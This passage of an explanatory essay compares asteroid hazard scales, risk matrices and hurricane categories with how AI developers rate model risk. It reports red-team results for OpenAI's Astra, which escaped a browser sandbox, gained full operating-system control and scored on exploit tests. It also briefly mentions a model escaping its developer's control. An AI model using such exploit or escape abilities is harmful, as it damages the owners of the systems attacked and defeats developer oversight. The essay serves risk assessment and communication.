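- f is the background frequency, the yearly chance that any object at all delivers an impact of energy E or more.

Multiplying f by T gives approximately the chance that a random impact at least as large will happen before the predicted date. The fraction is therefore a ratio of two probabilities, and the logarithm expresses it in powers of ten. A value of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as the background impact, +2 means it is a hundred times as likely, and −2 means it is one hundredth as likely. According to NASA's guide, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, events rated below −2 have no likely consequences, those between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, and those with positive values generally merit some concern.

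The formula accounts for severity only through how rarely impacts of a given size or larger occur. On this estimate, impacts of a megaton or more happen about once in 33 years, and impacts of 1,000 megatons or more about once in 8,400 years. If a 1,000-megaton impact and a one-megaton impact have the same probability and date, the larger one scores 2.4 points higher because impacts that large are about 250 times rarer. Chesley and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to comparing the *expected energy*, P × E, with the energy that impacts of roughly similar size would deliver over the same years.

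Their extreme example of why the date matters is Eros, a very large asteroid. Simulations suggest it has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth around a million years from now. The expected energy is 160 megatons, about 25 times the highest figure for any of the 23 objects in their survey. But many other impacts can be expected over a million years, so the Palermo value is only −3.9.

### Apophis in December 2004

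The asteroid Apophis, first known as 2004 MN4, has received the highest rating on both the Torino and Palermo scales. By 27 December 2004, observers had raised the estimated probability of an impact on 13 April 2029 to 2.7%. *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* (Binzel, 2004), a statement for the IAU, gave odds of about 1 in 40, a Torino level of 4 and a Palermo value of about +1.0.

The Palermo value is easy to check. At the time, astronomers estimated the asteroid's diameter at 390 metres and its mass at 79 billion kilograms. It would have approached at about 5.9 kilometres per second, and Earth's gravity would have accelerated it to about 12.6 kilometres per second, the square root of 5.9² + 11.2², where 11.2 is Earth's escape velocity. Its kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed, would have been 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, or about 1,500 megatons.

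The background frequency for that energy is 0.03 × 1,500<sup>−0.8</sup>, or 0.000086 a year, which is once in about 11,600 years. Over the 24.3 years from late December 2004 to April 2029, the chance of a comparable random impact was 0.000086 × 24.3 = 0.0021, or about 1 in 480. Dividing Apophis's impact probability of 0.027 by 0.0021 gives 12.9, and the logarithm of 12.9 is 1.1. Apophis was about 13 times as threatening as the background. Binzel's figure is the same result, rounded and based on slightly lower odds.

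Errors in size have little effect on the Palermo value. Astronomers later reduced their energy estimate to about 1,200 megatons, which would have made the value 1.0. Errors in P matter more, since a tenfold change in P moves the value by a whole point.

On the Torino chart, an impact energy of 1,500 megatons falls in the band for regional devastation, where any probability above 1% rates at least 4. A rating of 5 would have required odds of about 16%. If Apophis had been on course to hit Earth, it would have rated 9, according to Live Science. On 27 December, two astronomers found faint images of it in an archive from the previous March. The longer record of its path ruled out an impact in 2029, and the rating for that date fell to 0.

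### Two scales for two audiences

Chesley and colleagues did not want the public to use their formula. They argued that the Torino scale was better for a wide audience because of the same features that frustrated them, such as whole numbers and a large zero region. An ordinary newspaper reader has no use for the difference between −3.1 and −4.6, and might well find a negative hazard rating confusing.

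The separation broke down almost at once. In July 2002 the asteroid 2002 NT7 became the first to receive a positive Palermo value. Astronomers had posted the value on technical websites without announcing it, but Mulligan and Chapman's *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes* describes how prominent British and American news organisations picked up this "first" and alarmed the public. The Palermo scale was only about a year old, so the record was not very significant. On the Torino scale the same asteroid was near the boundary between 0 and 1. CNN switched to the Torino number within hours, but other coverage stayed confused.

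Mulligan and Chapman wanted astronomers to use the Torino scale consistently in public. They rejected calls for a scale in two or three dimensions because even educated people rarely understand two-dimensional graphs. They also suggested that the committee behind the scale could quietly redefine a Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to the nearest whole number. That works for Apophis, whose Palermo value of 1.1 gives 3.6, which rounds to 4. It fails for NT7, their own example of needless alarm, because NT7's Palermo value was positive and the formula would have raised its official Torino level to at least 3.

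The Torino and Palermo scales rank some objects differently. Among the cases that Chesley and colleagues collected, 11 possible impacts had Palermo values above −2, and three of those rated Torino 0. Their possible impact dates were soon, which raises the Palermo value but not the Torino rating. Conversely, 2000 SG344 once had a 1 in 500 chance of a 1.1-megaton impact in 2030. It rated Torino 1 but only −2.6 on the Palermo scale, because impacts that small are common.

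A writer for The Space Review called the Torino scale overly simplified, while *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, a Space.com report, mentions critics who find it too complex. Both complaints are reasonable, since the scale compresses probability and severity into 11 levels, and each level takes a paragraph to explain.

### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations combine probability and severity more crudely, in a *risk matrix*. This grid has bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a colour from green to red. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique, identifies mathematical faults in these grids that careful colouring cannot fully remove.

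One fault is poor resolution. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The other pairs share a colour or fall in cells whose order depends on details that the bands hide.

A matrix can also put two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose a grid splits probability at 50% and losses at $50 million. Project A has a 40% chance of losing $35 million, so it is below both thresholds and is rated green. Project B has a 60% chance of losing $15 million and is rated yellow because of its high probability. The matrix ranks B as the greater risk, but the expected loss is $14 million for A and $9 million for B. Cox showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. AI risks probably follow that pattern, since trivial errors happen every minute and catastrophes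 would be very rare, if they happen at all.

Many firms number the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores, which distorts the comparison further. If each band represents values ten times those of the band below, an event that scores 3 on both axes has about the same expected harm as one that scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, but multiplying gives 9 for the first and 5 for the second.

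Finally, the inputs are ambiguous. A dam failure might kill nobody or 500 people, depending on the time of day. If one assessor enters the average and another enters the worst case, the same dam can get two different colours.

The Torino scale avoids much of the ambiguity because astronomers calculate both inputs by published methods, but it still has the ranking problem. An object with a 0.9% chance of delivering 900 megatons rates 2, while an object with a 2% chance of delivering 5 megatons rates 3. The expected energy is 8.1 megatons for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the object with the lower rating poses a threat about 80 times as large. Chesley and colleagues wrote that the scale plays down very large impacts and raises smaller ones to a level of concern that is perhaps higher than necessary.

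Even a perfect calculation of expected harm would leave out whether people can learn from the harm and correct its cause. Suppose one AI model gives bad medical advice that almost certainly kills ten people a year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year, so a scale based on expected harm would give them the same colour. But investigators can count the deaths from the first model, and its maker can compensate families and correct the fault. The second model will most likely look harmless for as long as anyone uses it, and its maker may get no chance to learn from a mistake.

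### The missing background rate

The Palermo formula does not carry over directly to AI because nobody has a value for f. The asteroid value comes largely from craters on the Moon, which record impacts over a very long time, but it is still uncertain. Satellite observations of exploding fireballs suggest that a 10-megaton impact happens about once in 1,000 years, while the formula gives once in 210. The difference shifts a Palermo value by about 0.7, which is tolerable on a scale that spans many points.

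There is no such record for AI, because nobody has yet documented an AI accident or attack that killed thousands of people. Under a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year. Four years of widely used chatbots therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. Even that weak limit assumes a constant rate, which is more reasonable for asteroids than for AI, where it is implausible because the models of 2026 can do so much more than those of 2022.

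A substitute is possible in some cases. An assessor could compare the chance that a model helps cause a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 with the historical rate of natural pandemics of that size, which would give people a familiar reference point. This would not work for a danger with no natural counterpart, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. Even where the comparison works, the assessor would still need P.

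Engineers often estimate the probability of a disaster before one has happened. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. They can do this for a power grid because they know how often generators and transformers fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the method is harder to apply to AI. A neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed.

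Wisakanto and colleagues still think it is worth trying. In their method, assessors trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in society, then place each path in a coarse band of likelihood and a coarse band of severity, each perhaps an order of magnitude wide. They must record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines their estimates into a report card. Coarse bands avoid false precision, but combining them multiplies the uncertainty. If the yearly chance of a disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and it would kill between 1 million and 10 million people, the expected toll is anywhere from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year.

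Experts also disagree about the bands. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The gap is 0.9 points on the Palermo scale, and individual answers differed by far more.

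Asteroid probabilities can also be wrong by a factor of ten, according to Chesley and colleagues, though the error is usually much smaller. For Apophis, astronomers compared results from two separate computer systems, one run from Italy and Spain and the other from California, and a few more observations resolved the question. The tournament's participants, by contrast, argued for months and hardly converged.

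### Combine or separate?

There is still a good case for combining the two. A scale of severity alone would give its top grade to every large asteroid, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth, while a scale of probability alone would rank a harmless fireball above the asteroid Apophis. People with fixed budgets have to compare different kinds of danger anyway, and will do so by instinct if they have no method. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger have proposed a colour scale for global catastrophes, inspired by the Torino scale, to help with such comparisons.

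Combined measures can also be added up. The asteroid 1997 XF11 once had eight possible impact dates. The most dangerous had a Palermo value of −0.45, and all eight together came to −0.34. The Palermo scale is logarithmic, so the total comes from adding the underlying risks and then taking the logarithm. An AI model may likewise have many routes to disaster that each carry a small risk, and a developer who assesses each one separately could find them all acceptable even if the total risk is not.

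The argument for reporting probability and severity separately is stronger when one of them is a guess. Two experts may agree that an engineered pandemic could kill millions but disagree a hundredfold about its likelihood. If they publish only a combined grade, outsiders will see an orange and a yellow and can't tell that the dispute is about likelihood. Separate figures also show which one has changed. For the asteroid Apophis, the size estimate changed by little more than a tenth over four days in December 2004, while the odds of impact went from about 1 in 233 to 1 in 37 and then to zero. Reducing probability also takes different work from reducing severity, since a filter on a chatbot makes an attack less likely, while a stockpile of vaccines makes it less deadly.

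Separate bands for probability and severity are the better choice for AI at present. A developer could state how many deaths or how much damage it is considering, the range of probabilities its assessors gave, the period those probabilities cover, and whether the assessors assumed safeguards would work. It could still calculate a combined score to rank problems internally, much as astronomers use the Palermo scale to choose which asteroids to observe.

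Anthropic's published rating of misalignment risk refers to catastrophic harm, which roughly fixes the severity, so "low" describes only the probability. Replacing the word with a range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, would let readers see how much a revision changed the estimate. Binzel's statement on Apophis gave the odds and date of a possible impact and the asteroid's approximate diameter beside the two ratings, so a reader who doubted the rating of 4 could recalculate it.

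## Why can a rating rise before the danger disappears?

Apophis fell from Torino level 4 to 0 as soon as astronomers found old images of it. Twenty years later, the uncertainty about a smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, lasted much longer. The estimated probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 climbed for more than seven weeks, passed Apophis's record, and then fell almost to zero in six days. The asteroid stayed on the same course throughout, and the estimate changed only because astronomers learned more about that course.

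### Eight weeks of observations

ATLAS, a survey that searches for approaching asteroids, detected 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024. The asteroid had passed Earth two days earlier, at about twice the distance of the Moon, and was already fading. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's planetary defence office, puts the first estimate of the odds of impact at about 0.05%. NASA moved the asteroid to level 1 on 29 December, according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025).

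Two or three asteroids reach level 1 each year, and they seldom stay there. For example, 2025 FA22 reached level 1 in April 2025 and returned to 0 a few days later. Deen and Lam give its odds of impact at level 1 as 1 in 8,300. But 2024 YR4 kept climbing. The odds below come from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, except the figure for 6 February, from the European Space Agency (ESA).

| Date | Odds of impact in 2032 | Torino level |
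|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | 0 (1 at two European centres) |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 |
| 27 January | just over 1% | 3 |
| 6 February | 1.8% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

Three centres, one in California and two in Italy, calculate such odds independently. Their methods differ slightly, and according to Farnocchia they agreed in January that small disagreements were acceptable but that all three should cross 1% at the same time. All three crossed it on 27 January. Two days later, an international network of observatories formally warned the United Nations, which it had never done outside an exercise.

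*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full moon then interrupted observations from 9 to 15 February, after which the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could add much. The peak impact probability of 3.1% came from just two new position measurements. ESA's figure that day was 2.8%, and observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the next day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). On 8 March, the centres formally excluded the 2032 impact, according to Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*.

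The rating might never have reached level 3 if the Arecibo radar dish in Puerto Rico had not collapsed in 2020. Radar measures an asteroid's distance far more precisely than a photograph can. Specialists told Borzych that Arecibo could have reached, within a week of the discovery, the precision that took optical telescopes months. A Torino rating therefore depends partly on the equipment available to the people who assign it.

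### Why the odds climb first

Astronomers cannot measure an orbit exactly, so they calculate a region through which the asteroid may pass on the possible impact date. If Earth fills 1% of that region and every point in it is equally likely, the odds of impact are 1%. Suppose new observations then halve the region. If Earth is still inside, it fills 2% of the region and the odds rise to 2%. Another halving with Earth still inside raises them to 4%. If Earth is outside, the odds fall to zero. ESA (2025) gave the public this explanation on the day of the peak.

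If 1,000 asteroids each start at a 1% chance of impact, the first halving clears 500 of them and leaves 500 at 2%. The second leaves 250 at 4%, and the third leaves 125 at 8%. The expected number of impacts is 10 at every stage (500 × 2%, 250 × 4%, 125 × 8%), and in the end 990 asteroids miss. About half of those misses come after the asteroid's impact probability has risen at least once.

Real observations usually shrink the region in smaller steps, which makes a long climb more likely. If the region shrinks by a tenth, the odds have a 90% chance of rising from 1% to 1.11% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero. The average is still 1%, but an onlooker will typically see several small rises and then a drop to zero.

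Lumley (2025) explains in *Low-flying rocks* that if estimates are well calibrated, so that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals today's estimate. Mathematicians call such a sequence of estimates a *martingale*. The rule makes sense because an astronomer who expected the estimate to be higher on average next week ought to raise it now. ESA called the rise in February "an expected result", which is true only in the sense that a small rise was the most likely next step.

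The rule also limits how often an estimate can rise to a given level. An estimate of 1% has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching 4%, and at most a 1 in 50 chance of reaching 50%. Farnocchia used similar arithmetic to show how unusual 2024 YR4 was. Asteroids of its size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years. If one in 100 of the asteroids that reach 1% goes on to hit, such alarms should occur 100 times as often as impacts. That is about once in 50 years, assuming that astronomers spot every asteroid of this size in time.

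An estimate can also move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, showed that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as the person's uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, they measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 0.25. One swing from 20% to 60% adds 0.16 of movement. Two such swings add 0.32, which is more than the average total can be from any starting point, so a forecaster whose estimate goes back and forth like that for years is probably overreacting to news.

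As the region of possible paths for asteroid 2024 YR4 moved off Earth, the odds of it hitting the Moon rose from 0.8% in mid-February 2025 to 4.3% by June. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures along one axis of the encounter. The best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 kilometres from Earth's centre, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. The paths that would hit the Moon filled a strip about 2,600 kilometres wide, roughly 10,000 kilometres from the best estimate. On a bell curve, that strip contains about 4% of the probability.

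Before the James Webb Space Telescope looked again in February 2026, Rivkin's team gave an 80% chance that the new data would lower the odds to below 1%, as GB News' *'City-killer' asteroid update issued by astronomers* reported. For the average across all outcomes to stay at 4.3%, the odds in the other outcomes had to average about 20%. Webb's data cut the standard deviation of the estimate to 720 kilometres. With that precision, an estimate in the middle of the Moon's strip would have raised the odds to about 93%, but the new estimate was 20,000 kilometres outside the strip, and the odds fell to zero.

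The earlier 4.3% estimate was not a mistake. Webb observations placed the asteroid only half a standard deviation from its predicted position, and NASA (2026) attributed the change to better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path".

### What NASA's review found

Todd Borzych, an air force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 experts and reviewed about 900 emails and 70 major articles. He judged the public communication about 2024 YR4 generally successful because the two space agencies were open and accurate, and most news outlets reported a small but real probability of impact without sensationalism.

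The officials who commissioned the review had led the effort it assessed. Borzych studied what newspapers printed, and he makes a good case that the facts reached the press, but it is harder to tell from his evidence whether the public understood them.

Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing, and NASA and ESA staff gave a consistent answer, which Borzych thought helped. The agencies had less control over maps. NASA had asked some outside organisations to hold back maps of the strip where the asteroid might hit, because the errors were large and the odds would probably soon fall. An amateur scientist published one anyway, using correct data. A newspaper then redrew the strip across several countries that were not on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

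NASA had good reason to be cautious about maps, because a map of Earth leaves out the far larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. But its silence did not stop newspapers from printing maps. An official drawing that included the safe paths might have been harder to distort.

NASA's chain of command also had to approve summaries for the public, even though the raw odds were already on the agency's websites. Borzych estimated the delay at a few days at most. ESA published more and sooner, and a few outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was not engaged. The laboratory's orbit specialists suggested that NASA approve a standard set of facts in advance, including the current odds, the size estimate and the Torino level.

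Borzych also valued the forecasts of how the odds might change. Throughout the episode, Farnocchia simulated future observations and told NASA how likely the estimate was to reach various values. In January he gave a 70% chance that it would pass 1%. That was higher than the martingale rule allows, since his laboratory's estimate was only 0.55% on 21 January, which puts the chance of ever reaching 1% at no more than 55%. Borzych does not explain the difference. The European centres were soon getting figures close to 1%, which would fit the forecast better, and the estimate did pass 1%.

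On 4 February, Farnocchia showed colleagues that the odds would probably fall below 0.1% while the asteroid was still visible but might exceed 20% in the worst case. With the estimate then below 2%, the rule puts the chance of reaching 20% at less than 1 in 10. The next day, the space agencies' planning group decided it was too early to recommend a space mission. Knowing how the estimate was likely to change, officials could wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, when they planned to look again.

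ESA gave the public a simpler version around 6 February, when it said that it expected the impact probability to rise and then fall if the asteroid followed the usual pattern. When NASA's odds reached 2.3%, it said that astronomers might rule out the impact and that the odds might also keep rising, in an update preserved in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Both statements were accurate, but ESA's was more useful because its readers were less likely to take 3.1% as a sign that the asteroid had turned towards Earth.

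### Why AI ratings mostly rise

New observations rule out an impact for nearly every asteroid, but a developer's newest flagship model usually gets the same capability rating as its predecessor or a higher one. This is consistent with the martingale rule, which applies to a fixed question, such as whether 2024 YR4 will hit Earth in 2032. Each new model is a separate case and is generally more capable than the last, so ratings can keep rising across a series for as long as capabilities do.

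Whether some model will reach a given threshold by the end of 2027 is a fixed question, so if forecasters raise their estimates year after year, they have probably been setting them too low.

The Astra case began with a fixed question about one model, whether it had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI answered it within a month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that OpenAI could not rule this out. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, so it told the public faster than NASA did. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating.

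A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers could have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

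In separate tests with experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also found a way to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are strong evidence of ability, but the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. Outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement for the rest.

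OpenAI acted before it was certain. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI was already relaxing its precautions by the time the rating became official. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and when it announced the Critical rating, it also said it considered the safeguards good enough for release. In tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The broad release was "coming soon", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), with the strongest cyber abilities reserved for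 selected users.

OpenAI could have made its August warning more informative by giving a probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance, and without a figure nobody can later check whether the company's warnings are well calibrated.

### Precaution and the timetable

Anthropic had acted on similar uncertainty a year earlier. It had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer do so, and it activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. It called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

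The precaution was sensible because leaving out filters that turned out to be needed might have allowed irreversible harm. Unnecessary filters annoy some customers and cost money, but Anthropic can remove them later.

A provisional rating needs a review date. The policy in force in 2025 tied full reassessments to technical progress, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware. The current policy adds a Risk Report every three to six months, and each new model also gets its own system card.

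Reviewing ratings only on fixed dates, such as every six months, would be too slow. The whole alarm over 2024 YR4 lasted about two months, and Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days. Evaluators also need to reopen a rating when a model gains new tools, when someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities, or after an incident. Fixed dates are still useful when nothing dramatic happens, because people might otherwise forget that a rating was meant to be temporary.

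### Could an AI rating come down?

No developer seems to have publicly moved a model to a lower capability tier because of new evidence. Anthropic released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025, when its larger models were under ASL-3, but that was a new model's first rating. Fable 5's biology filters were loosened in August 2026, but the assessment of the model's abilities did not change.

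The absence of reductions is a little suspicious. Suppose a developer says "cannot rule out" about ten models, and each has a 30% chance of being above the threshold. About seven should eventually turn out to be below it. If none ever does, the developer may be issuing the warning only when it is nearly sure, or it may never finish the tests that would clear a model. The second explanation is plausible for Opus 4, because more capable models soon replaced it, leaving little reason to settle the question.

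Tests can also show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One working attack proves that the model can produce it, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. A failure is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to find the ability if it existed. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If testers who would find it 80% of the time fail, the chance drops to about 8%. If testers who would find it only 20% of the time fail, the chance drops only to about 26%. A developer that wants to lower a rating therefore has to show that skilled people with good tools, enough time and no safeguards in their way tried and failed, preferably against a pass mark it had published beforehand.

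Evidence that an earlier test had overstated the model's ability would also justify lowering the rating. For example, if Astra had failed on the fresh V8 flaws, its perfect score on the older test would have seemed to come from memory.

The targets can also change. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to well-protected systems in the real world, so if defenders fixed enough flaws and built sturdier software, the same model might no longer meet it. An old model that fell short of the threshold can also reach it if somebody gives it better tools.

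Stronger safeguards would justify a lower estimate of residual risk, but not a lower capability rating. Unlike astronomers rating an asteroid, developers have a commercial interest in lower ratings, which mean fewer refused requests and faster releases. An outside evaluator should therefore check the evidence before the rating falls.

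## What is lost when one category covers several hazards?

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra covered one kind of danger, cyberattacks. A hurricane also gets a single category, but it can tear off roofs, push the sea into a town and flood valleys far inland. Forecasters have tried both including some of these hazards in the category and leaving them out, and neither approach has satisfied everyone.

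### How surge entered the scale and left it

Robert Simpson, who had nearly drowned in a hurricane at Corpus Christi, Texas, in 1919, took charge of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in 1967. He looked for a way to express degrees of danger that the Red Cross and emergency managers could use. In a 1991 interview with Debi Iacovelli, he recalled talking to the engineer Herbert Saffir, who had just summarised for the United Nations what winds of different strengths do to buildings. Simpson thought the summary was almost exactly what he needed, but that they would have to "add the storm surge".

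A storm surge is the rise in the sea when a hurricane's winds pile water up against the coast. The hurricane table reproduced by the National Park Service gave each category a range of surge heights and air pressures as well as wind speeds. Category 3 went with a surge of 9 to 12 feet and a pressure of 945 to 964 millibars, and category 5 with more than 18 feet and less than 920 millibars (a storm tends to be stronger when its pressure is lower). Wind speed decided the category, and the table listed only the surge and pressure that usually came with it.

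For a few years the scale went only to organisations such as the Red Cross. After Simpson left in 1974, his successor came under pressure to release it to the public. Simpson thought doing so without more explanation was "a little bit premature". A category describes the extreme conditions in a storm, which not everyone in its path will experience. Simpson had seen one block of houses almost totally destroyed and little damage two blocks away, because the strongest winds blow in narrow streaks.

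The surge column caused more lasting trouble. Surge height depends on the storm's size, speed and angle of approach, and on the shape of the coast and the depth of the water offshore. A hurricane that strikes Florida's Gulf coast raises a much higher surge than an identical storm on the Atlantic side.

NOAA (2010), the US weather and ocean agency that includes the NHC, gave two examples when it announced a revised scale. Hurricane Ike reached Texas in 2008 as a category 2 with a peak surge of 15 to 20 feet, while Charley hit Florida in 2004 as a category 4 with a surge of only 6 to 7 feet. The old table implied 6 to 8 feet for a category 2 and 13 to 18 for a category 4, so anyone who relied on it would have expected nearly the reverse.

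After taking public comments in 2009, NOAA removed the surge and pressure ranges in time for the 2010 season and renamed the scale the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane *Wind* Scale. This made the scale more accurate, since no single surge height per category could be right for every coast. But people who had learned to judge surge by the category had to get that information somewhere else.

### Katrina, Ike and Sandy

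Katrina came ashore in Louisiana in 2005 as a category 3 hurricane. Its surge reached about 28 feet and caused levees around New Orleans to fail, and researchers commonly put the toll at more than 1,800 deaths and $125 billion in damage. Camille, a category 5, killed 262 people when it devastated the same region in 1969. Eos (2015), a magazine for earth scientists, attributed much of the difference to the storms' sizes. Camille's hurricane-force winds extended 60 miles from its centre and Katrina's extended twice as far, so Katrina pushed four times as much water towards the shore. The rest of the difference arose because Katrina flooded a large, low-lying city whose defences broke. A hurricane's category covers neither the width of the storm nor the state of the levees.

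Hurricane Ike made landfall with winds of 110 miles per hour, one mile per hour short of category 3. The National Park Service counts 112 deaths and suggests that residents may have stayed at home because they had seen the storm weaken to category 2. It cites no interviews with survivors, so this is a plausible guess.

In 2012, Sandy had only category 1 winds but did more than $70 billion in damage. The storm was exceptionally large, and the bend in the coast around New York drove the surge there above 13 feet, about 90 miles north of where the centre came ashore. New Yorkers would have learned little about their own danger even from a surge rating for the landfall point.

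### What hurricanes kill people with

Between 1963 and 2012, storm surge caused 49% of the deaths directly due to hurricanes and tropical storms in the United States. Flooding from rain caused 27% and wind only 8%. Campaigners for a new scale often quote these figures, but the pattern has since changed. In *New data from the past ten years*, Brennan, Brown and Pope found that surge accounted for 11% of direct deaths from 2013 to 2022, rain flooding for 57% and wind for 12%. Surf and rip currents, often from storms hundreds of miles offshore, caused another 15%.

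Better warnings may have contributed to the fall in surge deaths, but a decade without another Katrina would have lowered surge's share anyway. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026) attributes 36% of deaths from 1963 to 2024 to rain flooding and 33% to surge. Surge killed more than one person in only 3% of the storms, while rain flooding did so in 10%. A few disasters therefore largely determine the long-run figure for surge.

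Surge and rain flooding together account for 76% of deaths in the older count, 68% in the decade to 2022 and 69% in the longest record, so the case against a category based on wind alone is about as strong as before. But the kind of flooding that causes most of these deaths has changed, and that matters to anyone deciding what to do, because surge threatens the coast while rain can drown people in the mountains. Hurricane Helene killed 94 people through rain flooding and landslides in 2024, 77 of them in the North Carolina mountains, according to EarthSky. It killed 14 through surge and 65 through wind, nearly all of the latter under falling trees. That was the highest wind toll in the United States since 1963, so wind is still a serious hazard too.

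These counts all exclude *indirect* deaths, such as those from carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator or a car crash during an evacuation. Brennan and colleagues found nearly as many indirect deaths as direct ones in the decade to 2022, and no rating of wind and water will cover them.

### The dispute over a combined scale

Researchers responded to Katrina and Ike by proposing scales that covered more of a storm's features. The National Hurricane Center rejected the idea in September 2012, arguing that combined scales "tell users nothing about which hazard(s) are threatening them" and offer no guidance about how to respond. Someone facing a surge needs to leave low ground near the sea, while someone facing high winds may need shutters or a sturdier building than a mobile home, and someone facing days of rain may need to move away from a river 200 miles inland. The mix of hazards also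 varies from place to place within one storm.

The NHC preferred to warn of each hazard separately. It introduced surge maps in 2014 and a storm surge watch and warning in 2017. Jamie Rhome of its storm surge unit told Eos that the centre was "effectively de-emphasizing" the Saffir-Simpson scale. News organisations have not done the same. When a hurricane struck the northern Gulf Coast in October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall on Gulf Coast as Category 2 storm* (2026).

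The main argument for combining hazards in one category is that people keep relying on the category. *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones* (Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues, 2021) proposed the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which combines wind, surge and rain in one number from 0 to 6. Jennifer Collins, a geographer at the University of South Florida and one of the scale's designers, says people in her evacuation studies tell her "time and time again" that they would not leave for a category 1 or 2. She argues that if people are going to use the category whatever forecasters advise, it should reflect the worst hazard.

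Collins's main example is Hurricane Florence, which weakened from category 4 in the Atlantic to category 1 at landfall in North Carolina in 2018. She said in StateScoop's *Researchers propose a more holistic way of classifying hurricanes* (2025) that when the category fell, many people who had evacuated went home and others decided not to leave, before severe flooding. She believes that a rating that stayed at 5 would have kept them away. That can't be tested, but her account does identify a danger in lowering a headline rating when only one of the hazards behind it has eased.

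### How the new scale combines three hazards

The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale starts by grading each hazard from 0 to 5. Wind keeps its existing categories. A surge above about 13 feet rates 5, as does rainfall above about 30 inches. Bloemendaal and colleagues then apply three rules:

- The final category is never lower than the highest of the three grades.
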